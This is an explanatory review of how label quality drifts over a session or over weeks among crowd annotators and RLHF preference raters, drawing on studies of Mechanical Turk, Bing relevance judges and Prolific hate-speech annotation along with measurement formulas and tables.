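# How label quality changes with time on task among crowd annotators and preference raters

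## What can change during a labeling session and how it is measured

Data annotation means labeling text, images or other material to train or test a computer program. A label may mark a tweet as hateful, a search result as useful or a photograph as containing a dog. Much of this work goes to crowd workers, people who take small paid jobs through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. An employer usually breaks the task into small, self-contained chunks and pays a small fee for each one a worker completes, according to the documentation of GATE, a text-processing toolkit.

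Preference rating, a newer form of the work, supplies data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models. A preference rater reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would choose, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that developers collect these ratings because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula. Professional workforces now supply the data for the most popular models. If the raters' standards shift over a day's work, the reward model learns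 from the shifted labels too.

Each task is small, but one person often does many of them. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied three image-labeling jobs on Mechanical Turk and found that the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the tasks. In one of these jobs, each task had 50 question-and-answer pairs, which a worker checked in about three minutes, or under four seconds a pair. Workers who stayed for at least 100 such tasks did a median of 181, or roughly 9,000 judgments. Training is another reason for employers to reuse workers. Judges who rate results for Microsoft's Bing search engine had to read tens of pages of guidelines and examples and pass a test, according to Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) in *The Crowd is Made of People*. Some projects also have very few annotators available. Three students labeled all 3,565 tweets in Setswana,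 a language of southern Africa, for the dataset that Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) present in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*.

Time on task is how long a person has been doing the same work, measured in minutes or in items completed. A session is a run of labels by one person without a long break. Thomas and colleagues ended a session when a judge paused for more than an hour, and found that cutoffs from 30 minutes to several hours made little difference to their conclusions. A batch is a fixed set of items the employer hands out together. It can span several sessions, so a student who works through a 500-tweet batch over two weeks may take a dozen sessions to finish it. An item's position is its place in the order in which one rater saw the items, so the same tweet may be at position 12 for one rater and 430 for another.

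Drift is any systematic change in a rater's labels with position in the session or time on task, and decline is drift that lowers quality. To show decline, a researcher must compare the labels with correct answers, the rater's own earlier labels for the same items, or other raters' labels.

Labels may drift during a session because of fatigue, boredom or satisficing. Fatigue is a temporary drop in a person's mental or physical condition after sustained work, and rest should undo it. Boredom is a loss of interest in a monotonous task, and even a well-rested person may feel it within minutes. Satisficing means choosing an answer that is good enough instead of weighing all the options. The term comes from survey research, and Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) use it in *Annotation Sensitivity*.

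### Four outcome measures

The most direct measure is accuracy on gold items, whose correct answers the researcher already knows. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a protocol in which every chunk of tweets included four known positive examples and was sent back for re-annotation if the annotator missed them. Because every chunk contains gold items, the check is as likely to catch a lapse late in the work as an early one. But all four items are positives, so an annotator who had begun to apply the labels too freely would still pass. Sending chunks back also removes the evidence of decline from the finished dataset, unless someone keeps the rejected labels.

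Gold items are also expensive, because paying for a label on one yields no new data and detecting a small decline takes many of them. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.90 in the first half of a session to 0.85 in the second. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs nearly 700 gold answers from each half, pooled across raters. A single rater who labels 20 gold items in a session gives almost no information about a change of that size.

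Inter-annotator agreement, the second measure, is how often different raters give the same item the same label. It needs no answer key, which makes it the standard choice for subjective tasks. But you can't tell from a fall in agreement which rater changed, and raters who drift in the same direction may still agree with one another. Hidden repeats, which are items shown again to the same rater without notice, partly solve this problem by measuring how consistent each rater is. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reanalyzed translation-rating tasks that combined repeats with other checks. Each task of 100 items held 70 ordinary machine translations, 10 deliberately degraded versions, 10 reference translations by a human expert and 10 repeats. A careful worker should score the references high, the degraded versions below their originals, and the repeats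 about the same both times.

An attention check is an item that any attentive person gets right, such as a choice between a coherent answer and plain nonsense. The pass rate shows whether people are reading at all, but not how well they judge, because a tired rater can still spot nonsense long after losing the patience to compare two decent answers. A falling pass rate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a steady rate near 100% doesn't rule out a decline in judgment. A check on the first screen filters out people who never paid attention, but it doesn't measure whether a rater is still attentive an hour later. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020), a comparison of crowd workers and laboratory participants, mixed six checks into 21 video comparisons and varied the placement of its audiovisual checks across participants.

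The last measure is the frequency of each label, such as the share of tweets that a rater calls hateful. It can be computed from any dataset that records the order of its labels, with no extra data, but it is also the easiest measure to misread. If a rater marks 30% of the first hundred tweets as hateful and 25% of the next hundred, and the two sets of tweets are alike, the rater has drifted. The later labels are not necessarily worse, because the rater may have been too strict at first and then settled on a sounder standard.

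Kern and colleagues found that the layout and order of questions affected how often annotators applied a label. Several groups judged the same tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, with only the layout and order changed. Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions shared a screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. They found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets when they judged it in their first pass, and in 54.4% when they judged it in their second. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue in the second pass as one possible reason for a related pattern in how well their trained models performed. Fatigue might also explain the drop in offensive-language labels, but those annotators had just judged the same tweets for hate speech, and a tweet that falls short of hate speech may look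 milder afterwards. Label frequencies alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Psychologists make a similar distinction when they study the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a shift in the response criterion (how much evidence a person requires before saying yes) from a loss of sensitivity (the ability to tell signal from background). Label frequency alone cannot separate the two, so telling them apart requires items with known answers, both positive and negative.

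Response time is informative only alongside one of the four outcomes, so it is not on the list, although platforms record it and many researchers report it. People nearly always speed up as they work. Thomas and colleagues took faster labels and increasingly similar scores as a sign of less mental work per label. Other researchers have taken the same speed-up with steady ratings as a sign of growing efficiency.

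### How accuracy and agreement are related

Papers on drift variously give accuracy, raw agreement or a chance-corrected score, and a change of five points in one is not a change of five points in another. A simple model connects them. Take an item with two possible labels, and two raters who are each right with probability *a* and whose errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability *a*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)². The probability of agreement is therefore

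P = a² + (1 − a)²

Even raters who guess will agree half the time on a yes/no item, and kappa statistics correct for this. The free-marginal version, which Abdulmumin and colleagues use, assumes that with *k* labels chance alone produces agreement 1/*k* of the time. It then measures how far the observed agreement has moved from that floor toward perfect agreement:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With two labels this reduces to 2P − 1, and substituting the formula for P gives κ = (2a − 1)².

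| Accuracy of each rater | Agreement | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

A fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85 thus lowers agreement from 0.82 to 0.745 and kappa from 0.64 to 0.49. In this range, kappa falls about three points for each point of accuracy lost, so a drop in kappa that looks alarming may come from a fairly modest rise in errors.

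The table assumes that both raters' accuracy falls at the same time. If only one rater's accuracy falls to 0.85, agreement is 0.78 and kappa is 0.56, which is about half the loss. This usually happens when each rater sees the items in a different order, since an item that comes late for one rater comes early for another. Plotting agreement against one rater's position in the session will then understate the decline.

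Cohen's kappa, an older and very common version, estimates chance agreement from how often each rater used each label. Suppose two raters agree on 82% of items. If both say yes half the time, Cohen's kappa is 0.64. If both say yes 80% of the time, it is 0.44, although they still agree on 82% of items. A drift in label frequency can therefore be mistaken for a fall in agreement.

The model's weakest assumption is that raters' errors are independent. Suppose 80 of 100 search results are acceptable and 20 are bad. Two careful judges with accuracy 0.90 and independent errors agree on about 82. If both later stop reading and mark everything acceptable, they agree on all 100 and free-marginal kappa rises to 1, but their accuracy drops to 0.80. Conversely, raters can agree little and still produce accurate labels together. Five raters with accuracy 0.80 and independent errors have a pairwise kappa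 of only 0.36, which is "poor" by the convention that Abdulmumin and colleagues cite, yet their majority vote is right 94% of the time. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) argues that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient to ensure a high-quality corpus.

Changes in label quality are harder to measure in preference data, because agreement starts low and there may be no right answer. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists earlier figures for agreement between pairs of raters: 73 to 77% for text summaries, 63% for judgments of whether an answer is helpful and harmless, and 60% for music. Under the two-label model, 63% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.755. If accuracy falls five points from there, agreement falls by 4.6 points, compared with 7.5 points for raters who start at 0.90.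 The same loss of care is therefore harder to detect, especially since differences in taste already make the data noisy.

### What else changes as the work goes on

Even a sound measure can mislead if something besides the rater's state, such as their knowledge of the task, changes with position in the session. As people learn the guidelines, encounter difficult cases and settle on a scale, their labels may improve even while they tire. Measured quality may then stay flat because the two effects cancel out. Mathur and colleagues found evidence of learning in the translation ratings. Reliable workers' scores were slightly biased toward the score they had given just before, and the coefficient for this bias fell from 0.044 in the first third of the task to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last.

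Dropout is a more serious problem because it can hide a decline completely. Suppose 100 workers all start with an accuracy of 0.90. Seventy stay at that level, while the other thirty tire, slip to 0.75 and soon quit. The average dips to 0.855 before they quit and returns to 0.90 afterwards. A chart that compares the first hour with the last shows no change, although thirty workers became less accurate. If the thirty quit at the first slip, even the dip disappears. Dropout can also lower the average when no one's work has changed. If fifty workers with an accuracy of 0.95 leave and fifty with 0.85 remain, the average falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

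Hata and colleagues observed selective quitting in an experiment with different acceptance thresholds, where weaker workers often left when the threshold was high. These workers were weak from the start, not tired, but their departure raises the average of those who stay just as the departure of tired workers would. Kazai, Milic-Frayling and Kamps warn more broadly, based on a study of 19,200 relevance labels, that the conditions of crowd work influence who takes part. A longer task or a lower fee changes who does the work as well as how much effort they make.

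Item order confounds time on task in two ways. Later items may be harder, for instance if an employer sorts them by date or topic. Raters also judge an item partly by what came before it. In the translation data, sentences that followed a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than sentences that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the sentences in the same order and were biased in the same direction. In two other datasets, which asked for yes/no judgments, Mathur and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with workers less likely to repeat the label they had just given. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported a similar effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts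 lower subjectivity scores.

Scores may also depend on the date and time of day. In April 2021, one of Bing's quality scores dropped by close to 1.5 points almost overnight, when it normally moved by about 0.1. Neither the judging system nor the workload had changed, and new labels collected afterwards brought the score back to normal. Thomas and colleagues suspect, but cannot prove, that the cause was a major religious festival, which began just as scores dropped and which many people observe in most of the countries where the shift was largest. Judges also gave scores almost two points above average at 2 p.m. local time, and much lower ones between 2 and 6 a.m. A judge who starts after lunch and works through the night could therefore seem to grow stricter with time on task when the cause is the time of day.

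Time on task is especially hard to separate from other changes when batches follow one another over weeks. The three Setswana annotators worked through seven batches in sequence between March and May, so they gained experience and neared university deadlines as the batch number rose. Commercial preference data are also collected in sequence, and Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first weeks spent on calibration. The buyer also wants raters to compare answers from the current version of the model, which training may have changed during the contract. A comparison of week one with week six cannot isolate time on task, because by week six the raters have more practice, the instructions may be sharper and the answers may come from a different model.

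### A design that separates time on task from the rest

To counter order effects, Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each rater the items in a new random order, as the Estonian project did. Each item is then equally likely to appear early or late, and the preceding item's influence becomes independent noise that averages out across raters. Giving every rater the same shuffled list does not achieve this.

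Gold items and hidden repeats should run through the whole session, in equal density from the first tenth to the last. The researcher can then fit a regression of this form, where the outcome is a score or, in a logistic version, whether the label was correct:

outcome = baseline + slope × position + rater effect + item effect + noise

The rater effect accounts for some people being more lenient or more accurate than others throughout, so the slope reflects change within a person rather than change in who is still working. The item effect accounts for some items being harder than others. Terms for the hour and the day of the week control for calendar time, provided that raters start at different times. If everyone starts at nine in the morning, time of day and position in the session increase together, and no model can separate their effects.

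Two of the confounds, learning and dropout, need further correction. The slope on position is the net result of learning and tiring. A practice block before the measured items removes some of the early learning. Breaks help more, because rest should relieve fatigue and leave most of the learning in place, so a model can include both the total number of items done and the number since the last break. Rater effects correct for the changing mix of people as some drop out, but they cannot recover the labels missing because tired people quit. The researcher has to either fix the session length and get nearly everyone to finish, or compare the last gold answers of those who quit with the answers at the same positions from those who stayed, which would reveal the thirty in the example of the hundred workers.

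Broukhim and colleagues' study of preference raters comes close to this design. Each participant rated 20 pairs of answers in a balanced random order, and the model included the trial number along with effects for the participant and the item. But the only attention check came at the start, and the study used no hidden repeats. The lack of repeats is the more serious omission for judgments of taste, because they have no correct answer and the rater's own earlier choice is the closest thing to a standard for checking later ones.

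## Nine million annotations on Mechanical Turk: stable quality over weeks and months

Mechanical Turk workers wrote the image descriptions and questions in Visual Genome, a large image dataset. Hata and colleagues, several of whom had helped build the dataset, later studied about 6,400 of these workers across 8.89 million annotations made over nine months. They expected quality to fall because earlier research had linked long repetition of one task to slower reactions and poorer decisions, and many researchers thought crowd workers were satisficers who learn how little effort an employer will accept.

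### Accuracy over a worker's whole stay

The workers did three jobs. In the first, they marked five to ten regions of an image and wrote a short factual phrase about each. In the second, they wrote seven questions with answers for each of two images. In the third, they checked 50 question-answer pairs at a time, marking each yes or no. The first job ran for nine months and the other two for three months each. All workers lived in the United States, had an approval rating of at least 95%, and earned about $6 an hour.

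Workers did very different numbers of tasks, so Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of each worker's total tasks. For someone who did 200 tasks, the halfway point is task 100. They analyzed only workers who did at least 100 tasks, or roughly five to seven hours of work. The busiest 1% of description writers averaged 5,455 tasks each, equivalent to 45 eight-hour days.

A description or question-answer pair counted as correct if a majority of other workers approved it. To check this standard, the researchers judged 1,000 random items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%. They also sent 15,000 items to three new workers six months after the original votes, and the new majority matched the old one on 99.3%. For the yes/no job, a worker's accuracy was the share of their votes that matched the majority.

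| Job | All workers | Workers with 100+ tasks | Their share of annotations | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 2,674 | 657 | 94.5% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 2,179 | 128 | 70.5% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Yes/no verification | 3,913 | 177 | 66.3% | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues conclude that long-term workers show no significant fatigue, and the table broadly supports them. Still, errors in descriptions rose from 2.1 to 3.4 per hundred, an increase of about 60% from a very low base, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Individual workers' accuracy changed by an average of 3.3 points, up or down. If the published spread of 5.6 points is a standard deviation across the 657 workers, the average net change has a standard error of about 0.25 points, and the fall of 1.3 points is five times that. The changes in the other two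 jobs were between two and three standard errors, one down and one up.

The rise in verification accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2.5 million votes come to three for each of the 832,880 question-answer pairs, and the majority approved around 88% of the pairs that long-term writers produced. A worker who pressed "yes" on every pair without reading it would therefore have agreed with the majority about 88% of the time, which is close to what the long-term verifiers scored at both the start and end of their time on the task. The researchers' own check of 1,000 items suggests that most verifiers did read the pairs, but the score would hardly change if some of them stopped reading halfway through.

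Accuracy scores also don't detect repetitive writing, because a generic phrase can be true of many images. To measure variety, Hata and colleagues divided the number of different bigrams (two-word sequences) in each pair of consecutive tasks by the total number. Between the start and end of a worker's stay, this share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. That is a loss of 1.7 distinct bigrams per description task, out of about 42, and 3.2 per question task, which in both cases is less than a single phrase or question contributes.

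The variety in most workers' writing barely changed, but a few eventually submitted stock sentences that fit almost any picture. Hata and colleagues classify about 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers as satisficing. They base this on each worker's average variety over their whole time on the task, so the classification also covers people who wrote repetitively from the first day.

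Verification became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per pair to under 3.4. Hata and colleagues attribute this to practice. Spending less time per item doesn't necessarily make labels worse. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) found that crowd workers judged the relevance of documents better under a time limit, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per judgment. But the verification score can detect so little that the speed-up could also mean people had begun to skim.

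### Acceptance thresholds and early prediction

Workers' quality might stay steady because they settle at whatever level gets them paid. Hata and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 1,134 Mechanical Turk workers to four versions of a verification job. Each task had 58 image descriptions to verify, including three attention checks, such as the phrase "A very tall sailboat" next to a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker's rating was the share of correct answers on the last 30 attention checks. Two versions required a rating of 96% and the other two required 70%, although a worker below the threshold could still get a task accepted by passing all three of its attention checks. At each threshold, one group could see the requirement and their own rating, while the other learned only whether the employer had accepted the work.

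Average ratings stayed between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four versions, and neither the threshold nor its visibility significantly affected them. Workers who could see that 70% was enough still averaged 93.6%. The threshold did affect how long people stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see a 96% requirement, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it.

The stable quality is good evidence that workers do not deliberately reduce their effort to the minimum an employer will accept, but it is much weaker evidence about tiredness. The average participant did about ten tasks, which took around forty minutes, and fewer than 10% reached the fiftieth task. The checks were also designed to be easy, so they would miss a subtler loss of care.

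Hata and colleagues then used question writers' average accuracy on their first five tasks to predict their accuracy over the last 10%. They included only workers with at least 200 tasks. The predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone would match the overall mean of 87.8%.

Five tasks contain 70 question-answer pairs, so chance alone would produce an average error of about 3.1 points. Few workers can therefore have changed much between the start and end of their stay. A small decline shared by everyone is harder to exclude, because if every worker lost two points, the expected error would rise only from about 3.1 to 3.5.

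Some workers also seem to have kept changing for a while. When predictions were based on each worker's first 200 tasks, the plain average was off by 3.0 points, while an S-shaped curve fitted to each worker was off by 1.4. Hata and colleagues chose the curve because many workers seemed to learn over their first few tasks and then level off. A learning period that short would barely affect an average over 200 tasks, so some workers' accuracy probably kept shifting for longer. The comparison somewhat favors the curve, because for workers who stopped soon after task 200, the tasks used to make the prediction overlap with the tasks being predicted.

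Based on these results, Hata and colleagues advise employers to identify good workers early and then use fewer gold items. This works for telling good workers from bad ones, but it gives up measurements that would show when a good worker's quality drops for an afternoon.

### Declines that these data could not show

The Visual Genome data rule out a large decline in accuracy over weeks among the workers who wrote most of the descriptions and questions. They show little about how accuracy changes between the first and last hour of a day, because each worker's time on the project may include dozens of sessions.

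Suppose a worker does 20 tasks a day for 20 days. Accuracy starts at 92% each morning, falls steadily to 84% by the last task, and recovers fully overnight. Each tenth of the period covers two full days and averages 88%, so a plot of accuracy by tenths is flat. Only the very first and last tasks would show the decline, because the worker is fresh at the start of the first day and tired at the end of the last. Inexperience would also lower the first scores and hide part of that difference.

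A study of unpaid writing shows how much the choice of time scale can matter. In *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit*, Singer, Ferrara and colleagues (2016) analyzed comments posted in April 2015, counting a new session after any break of more than an hour. Within a session, each further comment was about 2% shorter and drew about 6% fewer replies, after adjustment for the user and the length of the session. The comments also became simpler and received lower scores from other users. When the researchers shuffled the gaps between comments, which moved the session breaks but kept each user's comments in their original order, the decline disappeared. The decline therefore depended on a comment's position within a session, and a plot over the whole month would not have shown it.

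Singer and colleagues also found that longer sessions began with better comments. This creates a second way to overlook a decline. Only long sessions have a tenth comment, so comparing the average first comment with the average tenth compares all sessions with a group that started higher. The same could happen with labels if people work longer on days when they feel sharp. However, Reddit is an imperfect guide to paid annotation, because a late comment may get fewer replies if it sits deep in an old thread, and commenters aren't paid to keep going.

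Mechanical Turk workers could also stop whenever they liked. Hata and colleagues suggest that people quit or took a break when they felt tired, and they contrast this with research on US Air Force personnel, whose mental performance deteriorated during long mandatory shifts. The finding of stable quality applies most directly to people who set their own hours. A rater with a daily quota may have to keep working while tired.

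The restriction to workers with at least 100 tasks leaves out even more people. It removes 94% of the question writers and 95% of the verifiers, who did about 30% of the work in one job and a third in the other. The results therefore omit anyone who grew tired and quit after 60 tasks.

### Busier workers and more practiced workers

Comparisons between workers also give little sign of decline, but they don't show how one person's accuracy changes over time. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins*, Marcus, Wu and colleagues (2011) paid Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether two photographs showed the same celebrity. A few people did much of the work, and the researchers worried that they would get bored or careless, so they regressed each worker's accuracy on the number of tasks completed. Workers who did more tasks were slightly more accurate, and task count explained 2.8% of the variance in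 accuracy (a correlation of about 0.17).

Each worker is a single point in this regression, so a person who fell from 95% to 85% would appear as a steady 90%. The upward slope may only mean that people who are good at a task tend to stay with it. The same problem affects *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), where 145 workers marked disease names in medical abstracts. The average F-measure, a score that penalizes both missed and false mentions, was 0.767 for workers who did more than ten abstracts and 0.791 for those who did a hundred or more.

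Evidence that individual annotators improve has to come from the order of their labels. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) write in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* that labels become more reliable toward the end of a session, and cite three earlier studies. One, by Maddalena and colleagues, was mainly about time limits. Another analyzes Räbiger and colleagues' own data, and Räbiger (2018) extends that analysis in his doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Crowd Workers' Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels*.

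In that experiment, 40 student volunteers in Magdeburg and Istanbul labeled either 50 or 150 tweets about the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They marked each tweet as relevant or not, then factual or not, then positive or negative. The time per tweet fell quickly and leveled off after about 20 tweets in the shorter job and about 40 in the longer one. Räbiger suspects that a progress bar encouraged the 50-tweet group to learn faster, because each tweet moved their bar further.

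The tweets had no correct labels, so Räbiger measured reliability by how well some of a student's labels predicted the others. For each student, he trained one simple model on labels from the learning phase and another on the same number of labels from the end. Each model gave a new tweet the label the student had given to the most similar tweets in its training set. The models trained on late labels predicted better at both universities.

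Räbiger interprets this as a gain in reliability, and it does suggest that the students had settled on a rule, though it is less clear whether the rule was a good one. A bored annotator who reacts to a few keywords is also very predictable, so mechanical labeling could score well on a test that should detect it. The comparison was also uneven, because the tweets the late model predicted were, on average, closer in the sequence to the ones it had learned from.

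The Istanbul group with 150 tweets showed weak signs of fatigue. Labeling times began to differ more between students later in the job, and a few students said they felt tired and became worried when those with the shorter job started to leave. In their follow-up on tweet difficulty, Räbiger and colleagues compared each student's first 25 tweets with the next 25 and discarded the rest, partly to avoid fatigue. This comparison can detect early learning, but it excludes the part of the session where quality would be most likely to decline.

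Practice over several weeks seems to bring only small gains. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Repeating the same texts kept difficulty constant, although some of the change may come from having seen them before. The average time per text fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. Agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score, and this difference could be due to chance. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among psychologists and communication experts and barely changed among the other annotators.

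The later labels were also slightly more useful as examples for a language model. Given 30 labeled dialogues, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 on held-out texts with labels from the second round and 0.521 with labels from the first, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the annotators' choices. By the second round, the annotators felt more confident but found the work harder. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6, and they reported more effort and frustration, even though they worked faster and agreed with one another at least as well as before.

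## Search results and tweets: labels that grow more lenient within a session

Two large datasets record the order of labels within a single sitting. One contains judges' scores for Bing search results, and the other contains labels for hate speech and offensive language that people on Prolific, a platform for paid research tasks, gave to tweets. In both, raters became slightly more lenient as they went on, scoring search results higher and flagging fewer tweets. Neither dataset has an answer key, so this shift alone does not show that the later labels are worse.

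### Bing judges: about one point an hour

The Bing judges rated how well a web page answered a search query, choosing from bad, fair, good, excellent and perfect. Thomas and colleagues converted these ratings to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points and fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates one slope for time in the session and a separate baseline for each judge. The baselines ranged from 7 to 79 points, and the middle half fell within a 13-point range.

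Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour of a session. In a second model, which counted judgments instead of hours, scores rose by 0.013 points per judgment. With each additional label, the gap between consecutive scores shrank by 0.016 points and the time spent per label fell by 0.16 seconds.

Over a four-hour session, 1.09 points an hour adds up to about 4.4 points. Neighboring labels are 25 points apart, so this is equivalent to a judge rating roughly one result in six a single step higher at the end of the session than at the start, say good instead of fair. The two slopes agree if judges complete about 84 labels an hour, or one every 43 seconds. At that pace, a four-hour session holds about 335 labels, and the gap between consecutive scores would shrink by 5.4 points.

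Most of the speed-up probably comes early in the session, as it did for the students who labeled debate tweets. If it continued at a constant rate, the time per label would fall by 54 seconds over 335 labels, so a judge who averaged 43 seconds would have to start at about 70 and finish at about 16. The scores may level off too, which would make 4.4 points an overestimate.

| Source of variation | Size on the 100-point scale |
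|---|---|
| Four hours of a session, at 1.09 points an hour | +4.4 |
| Hour of the day | −3.8 to +2.7 around the mean |
| Day of the week | −1.0 to +1.2 around the mean |
| Middle half of judges' baselines | 13 points wide |
| Two versions of the search engine | usually a few points at most |

The drift over a long session is therefore as large as the differences that the labels are supposed to detect. Bing randomly mixes results from different queries and ranking algorithms within a session, so each algorithm gets its share of early and late judgments, and the drift cancels out when the algorithms are compared. Drift still distorts comparisons between evaluations whose sessions differ in length. If judges work at a steady pace, the average score is 1.6 points higher in a four-hour session than in a one-hour session, even if the search results are equally good.

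### The time of day

Time of day is a bigger threat to such comparisons, because labels for two systems often come from different hours. Thomas and colleagues note that a team may score its baseline system first and collect more labels later, when an experimental system returns pages nobody has judged yet. If the first batch is judged at 3 a.m. and the second at lunchtime, the new system gets an advantage of several points. The time-of-day effect persisted in a model that included a baseline for each judge, so it is not simply due to different people working at night.

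Thomas and colleagues suggest mood as one cause, since other researchers have found that people smile less when awake overnight. The weekly pattern also varied by country. Judges in the United States gave sharply higher scores at weekends, and judges in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays.

Other tasks may be less sensitive. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice manipulated images, compared Prolific participants who started in five parts of the day. Ratings were mostly consistent, with larger deviations in one of the experiments. However, each group contained different people, so the comparison would easily miss a shift of two or three points.

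The drift within a session also depends on the time of day. When Thomas and colleagues let the session slope vary with the judge's local time, scores rose most steeply at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. They describe the effect as 23 times higher at those hours. The multiplier cannot refer to the average slope of 1.09 points an hour, since 25 points an hour would take a judge from one end of the scale to the other in four hours. Between about 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., judges gave lower scores the longer they worked, so the average combines hours in which scores rise with hours in which they fall.

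### Why the scores rise

Thomas and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to mental fatigue. Judges have to check a page's expertise, geographic fit and other qualities as well as its topic, and tired judges may find it easier to assume the page is adequate. The faster labels and the shrinking gaps between scores fit this explanation. Pay does not explain the speed-up, because these judges earned an hourly wage and faced regular audits. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more reason to hurry. They also concede that the interface may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click.

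Fatigue doesn't easily explain the reversal at night. If tired judges rate pages more leniently, scores should rise fastest among people who have been working since midnight, but their scores fall. Fatigue may make people lenient in one state and irritable in another, but then it no longer predicts whether scores will rise or fall.

Practice could also produce the daytime pattern. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema found that judges on a televised dance contest gave higher ratings over 20 seasons, and that professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again. In an experiment, ratings of randomly ordered short stories rose over two weeks. The proposed explanation is that rating feels easier with experience, as in the title of the Association for Psychological Science's press release on this research, *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier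 to Make*, and that judges mistake this ease for quality in what they are judging. If so, experienced judges should become both faster and more generous, the same two changes that Thomas and colleagues take as signs of fatigue.

Scores should be back at their starting level the next morning if fatigue had raised them, but not if practice had. Thomas and colleagues leave changes across sessions to future work, so we cannot tell from the published slopes which explanation is right.

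Familiarity with a website also raised scores, by about half a point each time a judge saw another page from it. This effect is probably separate from the drift, because the number of earlier encounters with a site had almost no correlation with time in the session (0.02).

The slope for the Bing sessions is less certain than its small standard error implies, for two reasons. First, judges chose when to stop, so their longer sessions may have had higher scores from the start, much as longer Reddit sessions began with better comments. A baseline for each judge does not correct for such differences between one judge's days. Second, judges on Microsoft's platform worked on an average of 2.14 different kinds of task a day, and more than half switched tasks within any twelve-minute window. If the session clock counts only search labels, someone who has just spent three hours transcribing audio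 begins a "new" session already tired, and the slope understates the effect of a long day.

### Fifty tweets on Prolific

The tweet study gave every annotator the same amount of work, which removes most of the problem of people choosing when to stop. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed Kern and colleagues' hate-speech data in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*. The 3,000 tweets were split into 60 random batches of 50. Each of 908 annotators in the United States labeled one batch, and only 1% of the labels were missing from the analysis.

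Beck and colleagues used a linear probability model, which codes each label as 1 or 0 and fits a straight line to the labels by the tweet's position, from 1 to 50. The slope was −0.00057 per tweet for hate speech and −0.00090 for offensive language, so annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to mark hate speech at the fiftieth tweet than at the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to mark offensive language. Given how common the two labels were overall, hate-speech labels fell from about 31% to 29% of tweets and offensive-language labels from about 59% to 54%, a relative drop of roughly one-twelfth in each case.

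Annotators used five screen designs, and three people labeled each batch in each design. Design A put the questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen. Designs B and C showed each tweet on two successive screens, with hate speech first in B and offensive language first in C. In design D, annotators labeled the whole batch for hate speech and then again for offensive language, and design E reversed that order. The following changes between the first and last tweet are in percentage points, converted from the published slopes. An asterisk marks a slope that Beck and colleagues found significant.

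| Design | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| A: one screen | −1.9 | −5.9* |
| B: two screens, hate speech first | −1.5 | −5.3* |
| C: two screens, offensive language first | −3.4* | −6.8* |
| D: two passes, hate speech first | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| E: two passes, offensive language first | −5.8* | −3.2 |

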